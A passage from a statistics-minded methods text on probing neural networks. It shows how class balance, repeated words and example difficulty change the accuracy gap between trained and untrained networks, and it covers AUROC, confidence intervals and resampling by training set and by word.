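| 20% verbs | half | 92.4% | 88.2% | 4.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Equal | half | 90.1% | 80.5% | 9.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 20% verbs | none | 88.8% | 80.4% | 8.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Equal | none | 84.1% | 65.0% | 19.1 points | 11.5 points |

The gap between the two networks grows from 4 points to 19 when the classes are balanced and repeated words are removed, although neither network changes. Balancing the classes alone adds 5.4 points, and removing repeated words alone adds 4.2. Each change multiplies the gap, so together they widen it to more than the roughly 14 points that adding their effects would give. Removing repeated words doubles the gap because the networks tied on those words, which made up half the test items. Balancing the classes more than doubles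 it again because the untrained network can no longer score 80% by always predicting "no".

The last column shows the same calculation for harder examples, with both separations halved. In the natural version, the gap is only 0.7 points, and a researcher who tested nothing else might conclude that training had contributed almost nothing to this layer. On balanced data with new words, the gap is 11.5 points. Harder examples shrink every gap in this table, but they could widen a gap if the trained network were close to 100% on the easy ones.

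AUROC can help a researcher find out why the accuracy gap between the trained and untrained networks has changed. On new words, AUROC is 0.92 for the trained network and 0.71 for the untrained one. Equalising the classes changes the accuracy gap but neither AUROC, while making the examples harder lowers both AUROCs.

The 19-point gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points, assuming 1,000 independent test items and independent errors between the two probes. Untrained networks also vary in accuracy. If their standard deviation is 3 points and the researcher averages five of them, the standard error of the gap rises to 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 24 points. The interval for the natural version is narrower and doesn't overlap with this one.

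A probe's weights also depend on which training examples were sampled. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to resample the test items many times while keeping the trained probe fixed, which leaves out this variation. In Braun's simulations, that method produced false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% to 2.5% for a test that refitted the probe each time. The researcher should therefore resample both the training set and the test items, and train a new probe each time.

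She should also resample whole words instead of single occurrences. If her 1,000 test items are 250 words that each appear four times, and a probe gets all four occurrences of a word right or all four wrong, the interval widens to about 11 to 27 points.
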